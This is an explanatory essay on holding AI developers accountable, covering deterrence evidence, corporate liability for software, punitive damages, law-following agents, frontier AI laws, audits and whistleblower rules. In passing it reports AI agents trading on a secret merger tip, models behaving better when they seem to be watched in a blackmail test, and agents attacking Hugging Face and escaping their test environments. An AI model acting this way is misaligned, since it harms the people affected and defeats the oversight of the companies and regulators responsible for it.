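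Boeing lost about $20 billion by most estimates, mainly because regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in response to the crashes. If Boeing had misled the FAA and no aircraft had crashed, it might have paid nothing. For AI regulation, this is the least encouraging part of the Boeing case, because AI companies' worst accidents may be rare, and a company that misleads regulators may never have one.

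### Does punishment reduce corporate crime?

The evidence on deterring companies is thin and mostly poor. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Neither punishment alone nor passing laws had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulation, such as regular inspections, had a significant effect, but not in every kind of study. Only combinations of methods had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

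CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a Justice Department web page that rates policies against crime, is more negative and calls all these strategies ineffective, including regulation. It draws on an earlier version of the same research, also titled *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), and counts only company-level results from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Simpson and colleagues found a small effect from laws and called the evidence low-quality.

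These results don't show that punishment is useless. The rating for punishment rests on ten studies, and comparing companies at one point in time can mislead, because the companies with the most fines are often those that break the most rules. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, point out that no national database of corporate crime exists and that most research describes sensational individual cases. Still, there is little evidence for relying on punishment alone. The same research gives better support to punishment that backs up regular inspection.

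### Recent enforcement policy

American prosecutors have become more lenient towards companies that confess. In May 2025 the Justice Department's criminal division promised not to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can expect an agreement without charges and a fine 75% below the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines.

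The deterrence calculation helps explain the size of that discount. If one crime in three comes to light, a company that hides its crime expects to pay a third of the full fine. Confessing is therefore cheaper if it cuts the fine to a quarter, but not if it cuts it only to half. But the offer also lowers the maximum expected fine for a company planning a crime, from a third of the full fine to a quarter. A company that avoids prosecution completely loses only its gains and the cost of the investigation. The policy can still deter crime if prosecutors use what companies report to charge the individuals responsible, which they remain free to do.

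Clemency can weaken deterrence further. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, about two months after a judge fined it $100 million for neglecting checks against money laundering.

In September 2024 the department also told prosecutors to consider, when judging a compliance programme, whether the company monitors its AI tools and can quickly correct decisions that conflict with the company's values. A company that never tested its agents would do badly on these questions, but prosecutors ask them only after they have found a crime to charge.

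### Crimes without a guilty employee

Prosecutors may have trouble convicting a company for harm caused by its software. Most serious corporate offences require purpose or knowledge, and the rule from *New York Central* attributes an employee's purpose or knowledge to the company. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis writes in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that software is not an employee and has no mental state that the law recognizes, so the inquiry ends. He adds that this rewards companies for automating too early, since a careless program exposes them to less liability than a dishonest employee.

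The gap mainly concerns crimes that require purpose or knowledge, when every employee is innocent. If a programmer designs software to fix prices, the company is guilty in the ordinary way. If the offence requires only negligence, one careless employee is enough. But suppose a trading agent receives a tip about a secret merger and buys shares, as GPT-4 did in Apollo Research's test. If the staff know nothing about it, the company keeps the profit even though no employee knowingly traded on inside information.

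*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) takes this to an extreme with a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. It would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they do. Punishing the agents would achieve nothing, since no one can jail a program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the law therefore traces an AI system's actions back to legal persons, which include companies. (A company without human owners would be harder still.)

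Diamantis has proposed two related solutions. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he borrows a theory from philosophy that a person's mind can include a notebook or calculator that does enough of the thinking. A company's mind could likewise include its algorithms. A court would ask what it would infer if employees had behaved as the algorithms did. It would infer that a human trader who received the tip and bought the shares an hour later knew about the merger, so it would treat the company as having known.

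His later version, *Employed Algorithms* (2022), treats a company as an algorithm's employer if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The company is then liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. A bank that trains and runs its own trading agent clearly meets this test. A corner shop that subscribes to pricing software benefits from it but has little control, so the vendor might be the employer instead. Many companies that use a frontier developer's model fall in between, because they write the agent's instructions but can't see how the model works.

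One objection is that software and people can behave alike for different reasons. If a loan officer turned down every applicant from one neighbourhood, a court might reasonably infer prejudice. A program might turn them down because of an error in its data. Convicting the company of deliberate discrimination would punish it for something that neither a person nor a program intended. Diamantis could answer that the applicants suffer equally in both cases, and that only the company can find the error. That is a good argument for making the company pay, but a weaker one for convicting it of a crime.

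His proposal works better for knowledge, which courts can often establish from what information the system had and when it had it. But a company's AI may be able to search millions of documents, and it would be unreasonable to treat the company as knowing everything in them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows through its AI, which auditors could record and courts could examine. No court has yet adopted such a measure. Simpler evidence will often be enough, such as a log entry from when the agent opened the message about the merger.

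### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for. A developer worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from one that costs $100 billion. A severe enough disaster might also leave no courts to hear the case.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. To make the developer account for the whole risk, the court would have to charge it $10 billion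 ($100 million ÷ 0.01) when the smaller accident happens.

Few companies could pay that, so Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer, with its own money at stake, could demand better safeguards or block a release by refusing cover. Weil would also make developers strictly liable for harms from AI's distinctive dangers, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

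American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. An award of $10 billion over a $50 million accident would be 200 times the loss. Weil accepts that the law on punitive damages would have to change.

Damages would also be hard to set. Nobody knows whether the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and the damages would differ a hundredfold. Experts could also disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a near-catastrophe. One could testify that 700 cooperating agents might have spread to power grids, and another that the agents were only trying to find out how their test was scored. Insurers would face the same uncertainty with almost no past claims to go on. They might charge so much that only the largest developers could afford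 to continue, or so little that the insurance had no effect.

Even a rough figure could be better than ignoring the risk, as courts do now. A more serious problem is that the plan works only if a smaller accident comes first, so it would do little about a system that behaves well until it can cause a disaster.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

People obey the law partly because they fear punishment, and an AI agent has no such fear unless its makers give it something similar. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, therefore propose that developers design agents to obey the law from the start. They mean agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Such an agent would refuse an order to commit a serious crime, as a good employee should. Otherwise companies and officials could use AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes without hesitation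 and never testify against them.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law without the agent acquiring any rights. They are most concerned about government, and argue that officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them public powers.

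Automation removes people who might refuse to take part in a scheme. The proposal would restore that check, because each AI agent involved could refuse. It could also simplify liability. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court could ask whether it had tested its agents for obedience to the law, which is easier to determine than whether a program had a guilty mind.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that developers train modern models instead of writing rules into them, so they can't simply install a command to obey the law. A model may also comply only when it seems to be watched, as Claude Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's blackmail test suggests. These difficulties are serious, but training models to obey the law is still worthwhile, because a model that usually refuses to commit fraud is better than one that never refuses. Developers already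 train models to refuse some requests, with imperfect results.

It is also hard to decide which laws an agent should follow. Statutes conflict across borders, lawyers disagree about what they mean, and some governments have made peaceful protest a crime. An agent that refused everything of doubtful legality would be useless for ordinary business, while one that weighed risks like an aggressive lawyer would prevent little wrongdoing. Law-following agents are most convincing as a safeguard against serious and obvious crimes, where the law is similar almost everywhere. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Diamantis also signed, calls the technology only "plausibly desirable".

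### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and could formally demand information. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the FTC also expects to question executives and examine METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

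Existing law makes some AI cases easier for the FTC to bring than others. The ban on unfair or deceptive practices dates from 1938 and needs no amendment to cover AI. It would be deception for a developer to tell customers that its agents couldn't leave their test environment when it knew they could. An unfairness case is harder, because the FTC must show substantial harm to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, and the attack's direct victim was a company.

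The penalties are also weak. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can obtain an order, then seek civil penalties if the company violates it. A first offence therefore leads to little more than legal fees and embarrassment, which weakens deterrence.

Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. The investigation may matter most for the documents it obtains, since private plaintiffs and other agencies could follow up whatever the commission makes public. Investors also have reason to watch, since Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents, according to an NDTV Profit headline.

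### When a company's weapon kills unlawfully

Companies that make weapons for the American military have a defence that other manufacturers lack. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia in 1983. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

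- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court's reasoning was that the government had chosen the design, and would end up paying for lawsuits through higher prices.

These conditions are hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon asks only for software that finds radars with a certain accuracy, and the contractor decides everything else, a court might find the specifications too imprecise to protect the contractor. The last condition covers only dangers that the contractor knows about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. But a company that falsified its tests would lose the defence and face a claim for fraud. The False Claims Act makes contractors who deceive the government pay three times what the government lost,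 which is about the penalty needed to deter fraud if one fraud in three is discovered.

Foreign victims have even less chance in American courts. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the harm arose from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

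In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed requiring a state to make such payments whenever its autonomous weapon commits a serious violation of humanitarian law, even if nobody intended it. Prosecutors would still pursue anyone who did intend it. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is a precedent, since it makes the launching state pay for harm on the ground regardless of fault. Canada claimed under it after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

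The proposal addresses the accountability gap better than the suggestion from Sparrow's critics that an officer accept blame in advance, because a state can fairly owe compensation for an act that no individual could control. But states would have to agree to it, and those that blocked binding rules in Geneva are unlikely to do so. Compensation would probably do more to help victims than to deter harm, because a defence ministry may care little about a bill that taxpayers pay years later.

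State liability could still put pressure on manufacturers. Under *Boyle*, injured people can't sue a contractor, but the government can still enforce its own contract. A government that expected to pay for unlawful strikes could insist on a contract that requires the manufacturer to reimburse it if faulty software was the cause.

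## The case for supervising companies before harm

A court can make a company pay for a disaster only after it has happened, and cannot collect more than the company has. Supporters of supervision therefore want officials or outside examiners to check a developer's precautions early enough to change them, as they already do for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard account of the choice between regulating companies before harm and holding them liable afterward. Shavell saw advantages in liability but argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

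Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $300 million on a safeguard that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society. But the developer's owners can't lose more than the $100 billion their company is worth, so the safeguard is worth only $100 million to them. They save money by leaving it out, even if they are certain a court would hold the company liable. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to pay for safeguards, because it has almost nothing left to lose.

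A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. The research by Schell-Busey and her co-authors also supports regular inspection more strongly than punishment alone.

The AI laws passed so far require each company to write and follow its own safety plan, because officials know less about a new model than its developer does.

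### The steps of a supervisory regime

A full regime has six steps:

1. A threshold determines which companies the rules cover.
2. The company publishes a safety plan, which describes the dangers it tests for and the results that would make it add safeguards or hold back a model.
3. It tests each model before release.
4. It reports serious incidents to the government by a deadline.
5. An outside auditor checks whether the company did what it promised.
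6. An official can order the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

Licensing is the strictest version of the last step, because the company may not begin until officials agree. It also requires the company to prove that its product is safe. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began sending back an application to sell the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of safety was incomplete. She didn't have to show that the drug was dangerous. By the time the manufacturer withdrew its application, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

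Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. No American law creates such an agency. The closest proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill does not appear to have advanced.

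### How the laws compare

The main laws are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The table shows what each requires of the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |
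| Threshold | 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety plan | Sent to the regulator, under a voluntary code | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
| Testing | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Company follows its own plan | Company follows its own plan | Company follows its own plan |
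| Incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Power to halt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

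The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of operations is an imperfect guide to danger, because better training methods let a later model do the same things with fewer. Unlike the American states, the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold.

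The European and American laws differ most in their penalties. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $900 million, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, which the company earns in about 18 minutes. If skipping some tests let it release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain almost $6 million. The American fines are too small to deter such a company, so these laws rely on publicity and on evidence that plaintiffs or other regulators might use. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's sale as well as fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

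From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement every year. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as owners and addresses, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The American reporting rules have a serious gap in how they define an incident. A developer in Illinois must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and any model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.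 The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident in much the same way.

Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report the attack to California only if the clause on deception applied, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute every part of that clause. Illinois will at least require developers to cover internal use of their models in their safety plans and to summarize the risks of that use every three months.

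### What regulators have enforced

The European Commission has so far only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

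On 6 November, the Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' intrusions, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission a full picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a problem for any reporting deadline, since the time limit starts only when the developer finds out.

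The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and has imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

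It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these intrusions. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers dispute how far it applies to the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from the models' "development" as well as their sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the intrusions as a failure to assess risk. This argument seems strong for models already on sale and weaker for those only the developer had used.

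California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan did not require them in that case. Without an outside audit, the public had little more than the plan's wording to judge who was right.

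### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether audits work comes from a randomized trial with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). State law required these factories to have their pollution audited each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

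The researchers had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors under the existing system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% did, so at least 52% of plants passed when they should have failed. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

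- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems became more truthful only under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than the auditors' characters. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator.

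The trial made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But the main finding probably applies to AI, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client in either field.

### Enron's auditors and Boeing's certifiers

Arthur Andersen had that reason when it audited Enron, an American energy company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that set Andersen's accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from any role in the account. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by $586 million since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy weeks later.

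The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed some of these incentives. A committee of the company's independent directors now hires the auditor, who may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client. The act also created a board that inspects auditors' work. In 2024 the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It concentrates on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and many audits remain poor two decades after the act.

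Boeing's case is different because the government delegated its own work to the company. The FAA lets qualified manufacturers appoint employees who certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. During the development of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a House of Representatives committee, cites an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the Boeing certifiers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

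The FAA also failed to keep up with changes to the design. Boeing's original safety analysis assumed that the flight-control system could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times in 2019 that several FAA experts learned of the larger figure only after the first crash. By then the agency had let Boeing assess much of the system's safety itself.

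Apart from this, delegation has a respectable record. American passenger airlines went more than nine years without a passenger death in an accident, from 2009 to 2018, while manufacturers certified much of their own work. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the certifying. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume the final safety checks on some new aircraft every other week, with the agency doing them in the weeks between. This is a cheap way to recheck Boeing's work, since inspectors can compare the faults Boeing finds with those the FAA finds.

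### What an AI audit law must settle

These cases suggest that an audit law has to specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, and who checks the auditor's work. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California addressed audits differently in two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026.

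The first, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The second, SB 813, lets a state agency designate expert "independent verification organizations". The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission designate the organizations.

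| | Gujarat's reform | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Regulator, at random | Developer | The company, from a registry |
| Who pays | Central fund, at a fixed rate | Developer, but not according to the result | The company, at a reasonable rate |
| Access | Visits to take measurements | All materials reasonably necessary | No right to see anything, but the report must state what was missing |
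| Rechecking | Random 20% of readings | None | None, though the state may investigate complaints |

Illinois's audit rules are strong only on access. Auditors can see unredacted documents, although a developer can require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor could still want to be hired again the next year. The auditor also checks only whether the developer followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

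California's registry does worse. Its best provisions forbid auditors to evaluate their own work or to negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's code. Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, the registry may at first have no audits of frontier developers to govern.

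Illinois could fix much of this without a new kind of institution. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organizations can test a frontier model, and some of them also work for developers. The state could still choose from a short list and change the auditor every few years.

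The easiest way to improve audits would be for a government testing institute to repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same model. If an auditor had falsified ten results, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Repeating tests works for checking scores, but not for checking a judgement such as whether a developer's managers take safety seriously.

### Whistleblowers

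Employees may know about problems that an auditor never sees. A 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 17% of large corporate frauds, and that money makes a difference. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money recovered from companies that defraud the government. Such fraud is common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain some of this gap. But without a reward, most employees had more to lose than to gain by speaking up. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

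Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US securities regulator, the SEC, has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million. By late 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies most exposed to the programme. Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people.

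The AI laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who happened to notice strange traffic from a group of agents might not qualify, though general whistleblower laws may offer some protection. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports inside the company.

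Whistleblower rewards would be a weak incentive under the present American fines. Even 30% of a $1 million penalty is only $300,000, less than many researchers at these companies earn in a year. The same share of a $900 million European fine would be $270 million, but the EU has no reward programme. Its AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

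Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI industry employees and contractors who report violations or security weaknesses. Workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January. It deserves support even from people who dislike audits, because it costs careful companies almost nothing.

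### Cost, capture and false assurance

Opponents of supervision object first to its cost. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers, which has $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.02% for one with $30 billion. The paperwork is therefore affordable, but delay could do much more harm. If officials held back a safe model for six months, patients and businesses would go without its benefits during that time. This is a good reason to limit licensing to models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it is a weak objection to the present laws, which don't require approval before release.

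The second objection is that companies capture their regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Illinois's bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with the support of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The companies more likely supported it because it required little that large developers weren't already doing than because they wanted to burden smaller competitors, which the revenue threshold exempts. New York's legislature originally approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

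Regulatory capture is a reason to write rules that leave regulators less discretion, such as random assignment and automatic rechecks. Relying on courts instead does not avoid the problem, because companies also lobby over liability laws and prosecutors also settle cases.

The most serious objection is that audits can give false assurance. Investors trusted Enron partly because Andersen had approved its accounts, so a bad audit can be worse than none. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for a similar reason. Its representative warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a service that summarizes public hearings.

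AI is harder to audit because a model may behave better when it appears to recognize a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Honest reports about an audit's limits would help. California will require auditors to list what they didn't assess, and under SB 813 a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

Illinois also fines developers that break their own safety plans, but this fine applies only to commitments in the plan. A company's lawyers will prefer vague plans, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with one. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum list of tests and specifying which results require a developer to hold a model back.

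## The case for light regulation and company restraint

Supporters of light regulation doubt that officials can write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. They would rely on voluntary standards, existing law and competition, and add new rules only for specific problems that these fail to solve.

Thierer (2023) makes this case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington. He favors "permissionless innovation" as the default, meaning that developers may build and test products without first proving to an official that they are safe. He allows exceptions for uses that pose serious risks, such as pervasive policing with facial recognition.

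### The costs of early rules

Rules written early often work badly because legislators have to guess which uses and dangers will matter. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on them. Bad guesses also do harm that is hard to see, which Thierer says includes lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. He adds that companies learn to improve a technology partly by using it, and cites the claim that regulation ended this learning too early in nuclear power and advanced aviation.

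Compliance costs also burden small companies most, since a firm with ten employees may need much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from their main duties. The number of state proposals is a stronger reason for concern. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a start-up that sells software nationwide has to work out which of the new laws apply to it.

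Thierer's third concern is rival countries. He thinks calls for bans or pauses are futile because many nations would never give up capabilities their adversaries are developing. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI.

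This is a good argument against a pause that only one country observes, but it is much weaker against incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which hardly slow a developer down. China requires companies to assess and register public chatbots before release, and its AI industry has kept growing.

Learning by trial and error works well when the errors are small and a company can correct them, as when a chatbot gives bad tax advice. It doesn't work when a release helps someone start an epidemic, because nobody can undo the harm. The case for light regulation is therefore stronger for ordinary uses of AI than for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

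### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill.

Trump instead issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. He also called for a national standard that would override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

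A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depends on judges or Congress. The government could argue that states may not burden commerce beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. California's frontier AI law was still in force in early December 2026.

One national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty different state rules, and many people who want stricter regulation would accept it. The moratorium proposed in 2025, by contrast, would have removed the state rules without replacing them. Not all companies want that. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for regulation of every American frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

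### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

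Using an external auditor goes beyond what California or New York requires. But auditors in the Gujarat trial reported falsely when the companies they examined chose and paid them, and a voluntary accord gives the government no power to prevent that.

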